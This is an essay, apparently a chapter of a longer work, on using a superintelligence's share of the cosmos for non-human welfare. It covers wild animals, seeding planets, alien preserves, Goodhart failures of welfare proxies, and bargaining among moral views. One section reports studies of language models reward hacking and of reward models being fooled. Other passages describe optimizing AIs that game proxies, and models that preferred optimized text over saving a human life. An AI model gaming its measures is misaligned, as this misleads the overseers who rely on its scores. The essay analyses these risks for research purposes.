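Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, argue from biology that many wild lives may be good. Predators usually kill quickly, and even slow kills tend to take minutes. Prey may also feel less pain than onlookers imagine. Rats exposed to cats became less sensitive to pain, and an opioid-blocking drug reversed the effect, which suggests that fear had triggered the rats' own painkillers. Browning and Veit add that writers on wild animal welfare list hunger, parasites and cold in detail but rarely count the pleasures of eating, play or rest.

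Browning and Veit's point that deaths are short is strongest for animals that live for years. A young fish that lives for three days and starves on the last spends a third of its life dying. They claim only that net-positive lives are plausible, and they think that settling the question requires measuring welfare across species and life stages.

### What to do about wild animals on Earth

Most environmentalists would leave ecosystems alone, at least healthy ones. This avoids mistakes in systems that nobody fully understands, and Browning and Veit think the possibility that wild animals have good lives is a reason for even more caution about intervention. But it also leaves every starving animal to starve, and inability to help would no longer be an excuse if a superintelligence controlled a star's energy.

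Some people defend non-interference for the animals' own sake. In *The Hunt for Kinder Practices*, a study of wild boar management in Wallonia, Belgium, stakeholders agreed that animals die harshly in nature. Several still questioned whether humans should limit stress in wild animals as they do in domestic ones, because they associated wildness with autonomy and freedom. This is a reason not to pen boar, but it hardly applies to a tadpole that lives for two days.

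People could intervene in ecosystems by vaccinating animals, feeding them in hard winters or limiting predators. The economist Tyler Cowen has proposed modest steps, such as not reintroducing predators to areas that have lost them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has gone further, arguing that people should hope for the gradual extinction of predatory species. With fewer wolves, more deer may starve, so either plan would also have to limit births. Johannsen has suggested that gene editing could one day help species with large broods without turning nature into a zoo, though he thinks ignorance about ecosystems should constrain any intervention.

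Environmentalists object that these plans would destroy what made the animals valuable. Predators shaped the deer's speed and the hare's alertness, and the philosopher Holmes Rolston holds that such evolutionary history has value in itself. A superintelligence could perhaps predict the side effects of removing wolves well enough to avoid an ecological disaster, but that would not answer Rolston's objection.

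Moving animals into managed or simulated habitats would give their keepers the most control. A managed habitat could supply food and medicine, and a simulated one could let animals run from predators that never hurt them. A commenter on the forum post *wild animal welfare in the far future* suggests that predation might be acceptable in a simulation, since death there need not be final. But scanning an animal and running a copy may not move the original animal into the simulation, and if no computer can be conscious, the simulated animals would feel nothing.

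The environmentalist objection is that a copy of nature lacks nature's history. The philosopher Robert Elliot used this argument against the claim that engineers can restore a damaged landscape to its full value. On his reasoning, a perfect virtual rainforest would be a sophisticated fake, even if the animals in it were happy.

People could also reduce animal populations by lowering birth rates, without killing any animals. *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception* reports evidence that lower birth rates increase survival, and that contraceptives have improved body condition in horses, Soay sheep, rabbits and white-tailed deer. The young seem to benefit most, because they have fewer rivals for food. This evidence comes mainly from mammals that people can dose or catch, so it shows little about fish that lay thousands of eggs. A total utilitarian would want to know whether the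 animals who were never born would have had good lives.

Environmentalists have a reason to oppose contraception for animals even when no species is in danger. Natural selection works through differences in survival and reproduction, so a population in which humans decide which animals breed no longer evolves in the ordinary way. Small populations also lose genetic variety faster.

Since the human preserve could be large, its governors could leave some regions wild, manage others, and compare the animals' welfare before extending either approach. The forum essay *Transformative AI and wild animals* recommends gathering data on welfare and addressing conflicts of value before very powerful AI arrives. Better data could show whether young trout suffer, but an environmentalist would still have to judge how much suffering to accept for the sake of keeping a forest free of human management.

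### Seeding lifeless planets

The non-human share would let people create wild animals on a far larger scale. One method is terraforming, or making another world habitable. Another is directed panspermia, or deliberately sending microbes to lifeless planets. Lasers would push a lightweight probe to high speed, a magnetic or electric sail would slow it at its destination, and the microbes would then grow and spread without further help. Animals might evolve from them after hundreds of millions of years or more.

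Sivula sets out the case for spreading life beyond Earth. The Earth will remain habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some red dwarf stars will shine for trillions. He adapts the philosopher Richard Routley's thought experiment, in which the last living person could save fragments of life with a fair amount of effort but doesn't bother. Most people think she acts wrongly, although nobody remains for her to harm. This suggests that life has value apart from its use to humans. If life is rare in the galaxy, spreading it could be enormously good.

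Sivula also thinks people might have to act soon, since humanity could go extinct before it sends any probes. This reason for haste is much weaker in a compromise future, where an aligned AI could send them at any time. Waiting would still have a small downside, as would a long trial near home. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, Asher Soryl and Anders Sandberg estimate that three galaxies, with about a billion potentially habitable planets, become unreachable each year. A million years of study would therefore lose about 0.015% of the reachable galaxies.

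Tomasik fears that seeding would spread wild-animal suffering to planets that now have none. He expects that many more planets can support life than already have it, and points out that small capsules of microbes are easier to send than probes that could look after the resulting animals. Terraforming worries him less in the long run because it would probably take thousands of years, and he expects digital minds, which would not need habitable planets, much sooner.

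People who doubt whether wild lives are good can still disagree about seeding planets. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and has no idea which there is more of, might expect a new biosphere to be worth about zero, while someone with a suffering-focused view would expect it to be bad. Eckerström Liedholm adds that the second person has more to fear from expansion than she could gain from reducing the number of wild animals on Earth, because that number can't fall below zero but the number of planets that someone could seed is vast.

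Others argue that the new animals would probably suffer much as Earth's do. *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* attributes the suffering on Earth to structural features of natural selection, which would also operate on a seeded planet. The draft paper *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* suggests that selection favours pain directly, because punishment generally guides behaviour better than reward. This is in some tension with Groff and Ng's model, in which selection limits suffering when failure is common, so the two arguments can't simply be combined.

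Contrary to a common objection, the draft paper argues that people can refuse to create wild animals elsewhere without wanting to eliminate those on Earth, just as they can condemn having a child in order to abandon it without wanting to kill orphans. Existing animals generally try to stay alive, while a lifeless planet has no one with that interest. Waiting also keeps the choice open, because people can still seed a planet later but could hardly remove a biosphere once it had spread across one.

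In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) advise a temporary moratorium on seeding planets with life until people can predict the long-term outcome, and Sivula also favours holding off for now. Both positions leave room for a compromise in which the kind of AI this share of the future already presupposes stays with each seeded planet. *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* argues that creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, and that people who send microbes could not meet them. The AI could meet these duties by keeping the planet's life to plants and microbes or by caring for any animals that evolved.

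People who value all living things could accept such a garden world, though those who value wildness might think it defeats the purpose. Sivula argues that we would hardly value our own biosphere less if we discovered that an ancient civilization had seeded the Earth. But the civilization in this example left evolution alone afterwards, so the example supports seeding a world more than supervising it permanently.

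### Preserves for extraterrestrial life

Some of the reachable planets may already have life. Baum and Owe propose to leave "exopreserves" around such places, which would leave holes in the optimized region. They compare these preserves to national parks, although some could be much larger. Their reasons for preserving Earth also apply to any other world with its own history of life, and they want to avoid repeating the mistreatment of Indigenous peoples on Earth.

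The amount of the share that preserves would take up depends on their size. If one star in ten had an inhabited planet and each preserve covered the whole star system, the preserves would take up a tenth of the share. If each preserve covered only the planet, it would need just the light that falls there, about half a billionth of the star's output for a planet like ours, provided that settlers could collect the rest without overheating the planet.

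The AI would also have to find the life before damaging it, and microbes deep underground would be hard to detect from a distance. Seeding missions face the same difficulty. Sivula suggests aiming them at newly formed planets, where life would not have had time to begin. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* mentions a "kill switch" that could destroy the introduced organisms if a planet turned out to be inhabited.

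A preserve might not be good for its inhabitants. If animals on a distant planet suffered as Horta believes most animals on Earth do, leaving them alone would let that suffering continue. Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve it. Tomasik likes the idea but expects environmentalists to want such habitats left alone and others to object to the energy the missions would use. Animals there could not tell us which side was right, but an intelligent species could. The AI should therefore ask such a species before trying to rescue its members.

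## Guarding against a wrong measure of welfare

Animals can't report how their lives are going, and reports from digital minds would be little better as evidence, since an AI could build minds to report anything. An AI that filled galaxies with such minds would have to rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for welfare, such as a pattern of activity that accompanies pleasure in the brains scientists have studied. If it then searched for the designs that scored highest per joule, it would tend to find ones whose scores overstate their real welfare. It might fill billions of galaxies with copies of such a design.

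This is a case of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that the effect depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which makes it especially serious for AI.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

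Garrabrant distinguishes four mechanisms of failure. One, regressional failure, comes from ordinary noise in the measure. Suppose an AI tests a million designs with a slightly unreliable detector of joy. The top-scoring design is probably good, but the detector has probably overestimated it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric.

Extremal failure happens when a proxy works within the range people tested but breaks down beyond it. Wind gauges, for example, may read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Similarly, activity in a certain circuit might rise with pleasure in every animal anyone has studied, yet no longer indicate pleasure when a designer drives the circuit a million times harder.

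Causal failure means changing the proxy without affecting the goal. A teacher who alters her pupils' grades raises the grades, but the pupils learn no more. Similarly, an AI that uses smiles as a proxy for happiness could manufacture smiles without making anyone happier. The extreme result is the cosmos of smiley faces that Baum and Owe describe.

In adversarial failure, someone else knows about the proxy and exploits it. Suppose a common government gives spare stars to the regions with the highest welfare scores. Regions that want stars would then design citizens who score well, whatever those citizens feel. Manheim and Garrabrant call the general pattern a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.

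### How much true value a high score predicts

Let V be a design's true value and E the error in measuring it, so that its score is V + E. Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed, and both have a mean of zero. Among designs with a score of x,

expected V = x × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

The fraction is the covariance between V and the score, divided by the variance of the score. If var(V) is 1 and var(E) is 3, a design's expected true value is a quarter of its score, so a design that scores 8 has an expected true value of 2. A higher score still predicts a better design, so it is worth choosing the design with the highest score.

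That can change if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider an optimizer that accepts any design whose score exceeds a threshold t. As t grows, the expected true value of the accepted designs returns to the average of all designs, under four conditions:

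1. V and E are independent.
2. V has a finite mean.
3. E is subexponential. Roughly, when the sum of two independent errors is enormous, one of them accounts for nearly all of it.
4. The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of E. Formally, t^p × P(V > t) / P(E > t) approaches zero for some p > 1.

The table shows one case, in which V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so an average design is worth 0. Both kinds of error have a variance of 3, but one is normal and the other follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. Each entry is the expected true value of a design that the AI picks at random from its top scorers.

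| Designs the AI keeps | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Best 1% | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| Best 1 in 10,000 | 1.98 | 0.14 |
| Best 1 in a million | 2.47 | 0.03 |

With normal error, a design that gets a very high score is usually quite good and somewhat overestimated. With heavy-tailed error, the high score is by far most likely to come from one huge mistake, so the AI's choice gets closer to a random one as the AI becomes more selective.

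The fourth condition matters a great deal for the non-human share. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that value per unit of resources is fat-tailed across possible uses. If they are right, and measurement errors have a thinner tail, nearly all of an extreme score would be true value rather than error. Nobody knows whether value or measurement error has the heavier tail.

Light-tailed error is safer only if it is independent of V. Kwa and colleagues imagine a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad designs but noisy for middling ones. V has a variance of 1, and the error has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling designs. Kwa and colleagues say that expected V goes to 0 as the score threshold rises. By my calculation it goes to 1, because middling designs with higher V are more likely to reach high scores.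 Either way, expected V stops improving.

Kwa and colleagues tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found that the scores seemed to have light tails. They doubt that these models' errors are independent of true value. A happiness detector might also behave quite differently.

### Features that the measure leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any noise if it leaves out something valuable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) gave an early formal account of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world that compete for limited resources, and a robot's objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level.

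Suppose a region divides 100 units of energy between pleasure (p) and autonomy (a), and its true value is √p + √a. It begins with 20 units for pleasure and 80 for autonomy, which gives a value of 13.4. An AI that measures only pleasure moves energy from autonomy to pleasure. Value rises at first, reaching 14.1 when the two are equal, but the AI continues until autonomy gets no energy and value falls to 10.

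The loss is limited here because autonomy can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value can fall arbitrarily far if an omitted feature has a low enough minimum. Their proof also assumes, roughly, that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Freedom from pain might have such a low minimum. An AI that counted pleasure and ignored pain would accept any amount of agony that saved it a little energy.

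### AI systems that game their measures

Today's AI systems already exploit the gap between a measure and its purpose, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, reports that DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% on one benchmark, while a sibling model with additional reinforcement learning, which trains a model to raise a score, had a rate of 13.9%. The survey presents this as suggestive evidence from a single family of models.

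The measures are also easy to fool. *HARVE* (2026) tested whether eight open-source reward models preferred good answers to answers that exploited the models' weaknesses. Their average rates of choosing the good answer ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. Against one kind of manipulation, one model chose it in only 21% of pairs, far below the 50% expected by chance. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of manipulation.

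These systems were much weaker than a superintelligence, and the researchers could tell which answers were good. Nobody can check a welfare score against real welfare in the same way.

### No mind, no pleasure or no welfare

A design with a perfect score could be worthless because nobody is there to feel anything. The smiley faces are an obvious case, but an unconscious machine could be much harder to recognize as one. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) discusses "functional" pleasure and pain, states that do what pleasure and pain do in thought and action, whether or not anyone experiences them. A measure of functional pleasure leaves out consciousness. If consciousness uses energy and does not affect the score, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result suggests that an optimizing AI would remove it. The AI could start with an accurate copy of a happy person and strip out one apparently useless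 process after another until no experience remained.

A design could also be conscious but have a signal that is mistaken for pleasure. In mammals, wanting something and liking it normally go together but depend on different brain networks. An AI that mistook wanting for liking might fill a galaxy with beings that crave things without enjoying them, much like Parfit's addict. If the signal went with distress, the result would be worse than an empty galaxy.

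The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) shows how hard such signals are to interpret. The researchers gave language models transcripts of two conversations, as though the models had taken part in both, and asked which conversation had made them happier. They also asked the models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. Williams reports that the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models, so either one accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other. The measures agreed more closely in larger models.

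The researchers then optimized inputs to be as attractive to the models as possible. The resulting images look like noise to humans, but models described them as containing kittens, hearts and smiley faces. In contrived settings, models chose optimized text over saving a human life. One such text lists warm sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand, pleasures no language model has had. The list looks more like a summary of how people write about happiness than a sign of what a machine enjoys, though it doesn't rule out enjoyment.

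Williams lists several other things these studies might be detecting, including preferences, judgements about value and role-play. An actor can keep track of a wounded character's pain without feeling any. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that a language model used the same internal representations for the emotions of its own character, its user and people in stories. A measure of welfare based on these representations could give a machine that endlessly wrote stories about happy people the same score as a happy machine.

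Even if the proxy perfectly measures what the founders take to be pleasure, their theory of pleasure or of welfare might be wrong. A philosophical paper with the same title, *AI Wellbeing* (2025), discusses a theory on which pleasure is the representation of an increase in net desire satisfaction. It suggests that some AI systems might gain such representations through a small change that made them assess, after each action, how far the action had promoted their goals. An AI that accepted this theory could fill the share with machines repeating that step. Someone who thinks pleasure is a feeling would say the machines were only keeping records. Better instruments could not settle the disagreement, because both sides could agree on every physical detail of the machines. The founders would have to hedge between theories.

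### What protection costs

If the proxy is right, every protection uses time or resources that could have produced more welfare. Small trials give up the least welfare. If settlers 10 million light years away ran only pilot projects while waiting 20 million years for a reply from the founders' descendants, they would use up 0.4% of the time a star like the Sun has left.

Trials are good at exposing noise. If a new instrument tested the design that scored 8 in the earlier example, its expected reading would be only 2. But a pilot with mild pleasures would reveal little about extreme ones, so at least some trials should run at full strength. Trials also need to be varied. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which measured how often AI models exploited planted flaws in 21 text games, a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict what it would do in another. And if no outside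 test can detect experience, no trial, however long, would reveal its absence.

Using several measures is an easy way to reduce error. Averaging k measures with independent errors divides the error variance by k. If var(V) is 1 and var(E) is 3, the expected V is a quarter of the score with one measure, half the average score with three, and four fifths with twelve. But averaging can't remove an error that all the measures share. If a third of the error variance is shared, the expected V never rises above half the average score, however many measures the AI uses.

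It is hard to establish that measures of welfare are independent of each other. The Center for AI Safety trained its optimized inputs only on the models' choices, but the inputs also shifted the models' self-reports and the tone of their replies. The researchers take this as evidence that the measures reflect one underlying thing, but we would also expect it if all the measures shared the same error. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compares what models said they preferred with how they moved through a virtual environment and which topics they chose. The two agreed reliably, though more closely in some models than others. The models' answers to a questionnaire on autonomy and purpose changed with the wording, and Tagliabue and Dung are unsure whether they are measuring welfare at all.

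Requiring a design to pass every test is stricter than averaging the results and can lose more value by rejecting good designs. If each of five tests independently rejects a good design 10% of the time, about 41% of good designs will fail at least one. The loss is small if the designs that pass are nearly as good, but large if a rejected design was far better than the rest.

An AI could also stop short of the maximum, for example by choosing at random from the best 1% of designs. In the table, this raises the expected value from 0.03 to 0.63 if the error is heavy-tailed, but lowers it by nearly half, from 2.47 to 1.33, if the error is normal. The loss could be far larger if a few designs really are thousands of times better than the rest. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about capping the reward itself. A cap prevents the catastrophic result, but it would leave a stock-trading AI with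 no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Dividing the share among several designs protects against total failure. Suppose each of ten designs has an independent 50% chance of producing real welfare. If the whole share goes to one design, the chance of wasting everything is 50%, but if all ten get equal parts, it is about 0.1%. Expected welfare is the same either way, so someone with a linear view gains nothing by dividing the share unless she can later move resources to the designs that work. Someone with a bounded view gains a great deal. However, if the proxy was right and the other nine designs were half as efficient as the best one, dividing the share would lose 45% of the value. The protection is also weaker if the designs can all fail for the same reason. Ten programs on ordinary computers would all fail if no such computer can be conscious, so at least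 one design should use other hardware, perhaps living tissue.

If founders keep their decisions reversible, they can correct a proxy after they learn more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who regularly updates a robot's objective can keep improving the world if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the person's reactions. The person must also include in the objective the features that matter most at each stage. Founders could take millions of years to react to events in a distant galaxy, so the AI would have to expand its projects there very slowly or leave the decision to supervisors on the spot. The AI could keep some energy in reserve in case the design changed, but starlight that nobody collects is lost. The AI would also have to keep accepting new instructions, which would give an impostor a way to send false ones.

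If the first design produced minds whose lives were good but not as good as possible, the founders could follow Baum and Owe's rule of leaving old regions alone and use the improved design only for new minds. They would lose some value for as long as the old minds kept running, but less if they had created only a few before they trusted the measure.

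## Dividing the share among rival moral aims

Even if the founders agreed on what welfare is, they might try several designs in case their measure of it was faulty. But they will probably disagree about what the share is for, and each could then regard most of the others' galaxies as wasted. How much this matters depends on how many galaxies each view needs.

### Views that need very little

Suppose a gardener wants galaxies full of gardens and values x of them at x/(x + 1). With 99 galaxies, she gets 99% of the most value she could ever get. If a party with a linear view held 20 billion galaxies and gave her those 99, it would lose about five billionths of its share. A million parties like the gardener, each with a different wish, could have 99 galaxies apiece and together use about half a percent of the share. Forethought recommends setting aside a small fraction of resources for views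 of this kind because the linear views would lose so little.

Some bounded views are harder to satisfy. If the gardener valued x galaxies at x/(x + k), she would need k galaxies to get halfway to her ceiling and 99k to get 99% of it. If k were 100 million, reaching 99% would take about half the share. A party might therefore exaggerate k to get more. Choices between gambles could help expose this, because someone with a k of 1 should prefer ten galaxies for certain to an even chance of 1,000 or none, while someone with a k of 100 million should prefer the gamble. But a party who knew the purpose of the question could lie about its choices too.

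The gardener might also hold out for more than 99. Economists often predict the result of a negotiation with a rule due to John Nash, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without a deal. Suppose N is the number of galaxies, and neither party gets anything without a deal. Nash's rule then maximizes

x/(x + 1) × (N − x),

which gives the gardener √(N + 1) − 1 galaxies, or about 141,000. The linear party still keeps 99.9993% of the share.

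Forethought points out that the same procedure can give very different results depending on when the parties bargain. Suppose the gardener also has a faint linear wish, so that owning the whole share would add 0.01 to her score. If she bargains at the start, she gets about 142,000 galaxies. If she already has a million galaxies when the parties negotiate over the rest, Nash's rule gives her nearly half of what remains. Her gardens have already satisfied the strong wish, so only the faint one is left, and its faintness doesn't affect the split. Parties with linear views should therefore try to settle with her early.

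### When two views both want everything

Bargaining is harder between two linear views with different best uses. Suppose hedonists want only bliss, objective-list theorists want only wisdom, and neither sees any value in the other's galaxies. If the hedonists get a fraction f of the share, they achieve f of the value they would get from the whole share, and the objective-list theorists achieve 1 − f, so neither side can gain unless the other loses.

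Two groups with rival moral views can both gain only from a hybrid good, a use of resources that scores well on both views. Forethought's example is a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If each galaxy of this society were worth 60% as much as a galaxy of pure bliss to hedonists, and 60% as much as a galaxy of pure wisdom to those who value wisdom, both groups would prefer it to an even split of the galaxies between bliss and wisdom.

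A hybrid can also help when the starting shares are unequal. If the two sides divide the galaxies, their scores add up to 100%, so a hybrid is useful if its two scores add up to more than that. Suppose the objective-list theorists start with 80% of the share. If the parties put half of the share into the hybrid that scores 60% for each side and half into pure wisdom, the objective-list theorists still score 80%, and the hedonists rise from 20% to 30%.

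Any gain from combining two goods in one mind has to come from something that both goods use. Suppose a blissful mind spends a third of its power on being conscious and the rest on bliss, and a wise mind spends a third on consciousness and the rest on wisdom. One mind with both goods would need five thirds as much power as either, so each joule would produce three fifths as much of each good as it would in a mind with only that good. If bliss and wisdom had nothing in common, the figure would be one half, which is no better than dividing the galaxies equally between the parties.

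Moorhouse and MacAskill think hybrids like this are possible in principle but unlikely between linear views, because the most efficient use on each view is probably very specific. A life designed for ever more pleasure might turn into undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy. Fat tails make the problem worse. If minds capable of wisdom produced at most a thousandth as much pleasure per joule as hedonium, a hybrid would have to score above 99.9% of the maximum on wisdom to beat a simple division.

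Similar-looking views may have even less to offer each other. In another example, two people both value worship but serve different gods, and no act of worship honours both. Either could more easily bargain with an environmentalist than with the other.

Such bargains are examples of moral trade, an exchange that each party makes because it improves the world by their own standards. Someone who cares about litter might agree to recycle if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops littering. Parties to the share could trade because they want different things. One might want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from their stars, while another might not need planets. One might want galaxies soon, while another might not mind waiting. They could also differ in how much risk they accept, since aliens might already have settled some distant galaxies. A linear party would give up 100 safe galaxies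 for a cluster of 300 that had an even chance of being entirely taken. If that cluster was all the gardener had, she would accept the swap, because her expected score would rise from about 50% of her maximum to 99%.

People who care about digital minds could gain a great deal from trade if most others were indifferent to them. The majority would ask little in return for treating those minds well, provided that doing so took few resources. Forethought expects superintelligence to help by making contracts enforceable and negotiation easy. But majority voting could prevent such trades, because a majority might ban activities it considers worthless, even if a minority values them highly.

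People with linear views have little to trade with each other, so their starting shares matter a great deal. Forethought guesses very roughly that if one person in 100 has altruistic aims, about one in ten of the people with linear aims will have altruistic ones. The others with linear aims might want galaxies as collector's items or ever more shrines to themselves.

### Why founders might spread the share

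Founders who give 60% of a region to societies of researchers and 40% to hedonium might do so because they disagreed and struck a deal, because one founder was unsure which use was better, or because they valued variety for itself.

Uncertainty about which aim is right is the weakest reason for this division. Suppose one founder gives perfectionism a probability of 60% and hedonism 40%, value is proportional to resources on both views, and she values a galaxy's best use equally under each. Filling the region with researchers, as perfectionism favors, has an expected value of 0.6, while a 60/40 split has 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. As with insurance against a faulty measure, she has reason to divide the region mainly if each added galaxy is worth less than the last or if she can move resources later.

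People who disagree can have good reason to divide the region even if each is certain of their own view. Someone who accepts the Saturation View would want several ways of life even if everyone agreed and nobody was in doubt. She would also object if the two parts of the region came to resemble each other, whereas parties who only wanted their own galaxies would not mind.

The reason for dividing the share affects how the division changes with new evidence. If scientists proved that hedonium feels nothing, a founder who had divided the share out of moral uncertainty would give hedonium's galaxies to the researchers. A founder who valued variety would look for another kind of good experience to put there. If the division came from a deal, the hedonists would keep their 40% and choose a new use for it.

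### Averaging over moral views

A founder who wants to average over moral views needs a common scale for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much depends on the choice of scale using three views, each given a probability of one third. One view sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be, one limits both, and one limits only how good it can be.

| Outcome | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
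|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia averages (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, across the three views. Guaranteeing it is therefore about as good as a 53% chance of the best future and a 47% chance of extinction. But this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. The views don't imply this, because their rankings of gambles don't establish a common scale of value.

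Other common scales give quite different answers. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future. The next table applies four scales to the numbers above, treating the terrible future as the worst feasible one. Each average is rescaled so that extinction is 0 and the best future is 1.

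| What the views are assumed to agree on | Common-sense utopia | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Distance from worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Distance from worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Comparison of views in pairs | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Comparing views in pairs requires two judgements. The unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling both count every bad in full, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. The two bounded views have the same ceiling, so the best future should be equally good on both. To satisfy both conditions, we multiply every number in the unbounded column by 10,000. The ambitious option is then ten times as good as the safe one, although it was far worse than extinction on the first scale.

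Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three scales because they depend on the size of the reachable universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On these scales, someone who learned this should have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices among familiar options, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer either the comparison in pairs or a method that gives each view the same variance over a range of possible outcomes. With their illustrative numbers, the variance method puts the safe option only slightly ahead. Both methods give the unbounded view more influence over choices between good futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention the reply that the stakes for an unbounded view are highest in possible universes much richer than ours, so its influence here might be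 reduced in return for more influence there.

This dispute matters much less for dividing galaxies than for choosing gambles. Suppose x galaxies are worth x/(x + 1) on the bounded views, ignoring suffering. If the founder scales all the views so that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on each, she should give the bounded views about 200,000 galaxies. If she compares the views in pairs instead, she should give them about 2,000. The unbounded view gets over 99.99% of the share either way.

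Between two linear views, though, the founder should give the whole share to whichever has the larger product of probability and stakes. A small change in the scale used to compare the stakes could therefore move all 20 billion galaxies from bliss to wisdom. A founder who finds this arbitrary could instead divide the share in proportion to each view's probability, then make any trades that are better according to both views. This avoids the sudden jumps but ignores how much more may be at stake on one view than on the other.

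### Segments with different aims

Baum and Owe suggest a way to avoid choosing one aim for the whole share. They divide everything outside the human preserve into slices that spread out from Earth like pieces of a pie, and an AI optimizes each slice for a different set of values. They call this a "pienary". The slices can differ in size, and Baum and Owe leave the sizes to a moral or political process. A faction could also apply their plan for successive bands to its own slice, improving its aim as the slice extended outwards.

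Each faction could receive a cone of space extending outward from Earth. A faction with 1% of the share would get a cone about 23 degrees across. Every faction could begin near Earth and expand through its own territory, with the same mix of near and distant galaxies as everyone else. Concentric shells would suit factions that value distance differently, but the owners of the outer shells would have to cross the inner ones. Founders could start with cones and let factions swap galaxies.

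Baum and Owe also consider giving extraterrestrial civilizations regions of their own, each divided among the values found there. An AI from Earth would probably be far stronger or far weaker than any civilization it met. A stronger AI would share only if humans had told it to, and Baum and Owe are unsure whether humans would be so generous.

Dividing the share into separate territories works well for factions that want to fill galaxies with something, but badly for those that care what happens in other factions' territory. If a suffering-focused faction owns a tenth of the share and leaves it empty, it prevents a tenth of the suffering. If it instead gives its territory to the other factions in return for safeguards that remove nine tenths of the suffering everywhere, it prevents nine times as much. The other factions' territory grows by a ninth, so they also gain if the safeguards use less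 than a tenth of their new total energy.

### Keeping a reserve

The founders need not assign every galaxy immediately. Baum and Owe mention two proposals for delaying the decision. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel's "AI nanny" would guide careful consideration, while in the philosopher Toby Ord's "long reflection" humans would lead it. Keeping some galaxies unassigned would make it possible to act on the conclusions.

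Forethought expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. But people may not accept the conclusions, and Forethought compares explaining them to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Baum and Owe note that philosophers have studied ethics for millennia without reaching consensus. If part of the share is held back while people reflect, it should therefore have a closing date and a rule for dividing it if nobody has changed their mind by then.

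Soryl and Sandberg estimate that waiting 10,000 years would put only 1.5 millionths of the share's galaxies out of reach. Founders could avoid most of that loss by sending machines to occupy the reserve without developing it, though starlight would still go to waste.

The expected loss from political risk could be much larger. If there were a one-in-100,000 chance each year that somebody seized the reserve, the chance over 10,000 years would be about 10%. Over a million years, seizure would be almost certain. To justify a 10,000-year wait, reflection would have to improve the use of the reserve by more than a tenth. That may be a modest requirement. MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is below 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If today's best guess about how to use the reserve would also achieve 10% of the best feasible value, even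 a 2% chance of finding the best use through reflection would raise the expected value by 18%.

Some parties would also lose by waiting. If someone cares 0.1% less about each successive year, a galaxy she receives in 1,000 years is worth only 37% as much to her as one she receives today. Founders should satisfy impatient parties first and take the reserve from the patient parties' portions.

### What surveys can show

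Founders might ask the public how to divide the share. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) polled readers of Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* and other visitors to the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. It asked what a future civilization should strive for, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. It also asked people to choose among 12 scenarios from the book. The published results cover the first 14,866 participants.

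A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but these people chose to take part, and a large sample doesn't correct for that. Suppose 40% of the public want life to spread into space, and they are twice as likely as others to take the survey. About 57% of the answers would then favour it. The survey is better evidence of which aims interested people have than of how many people have each one.

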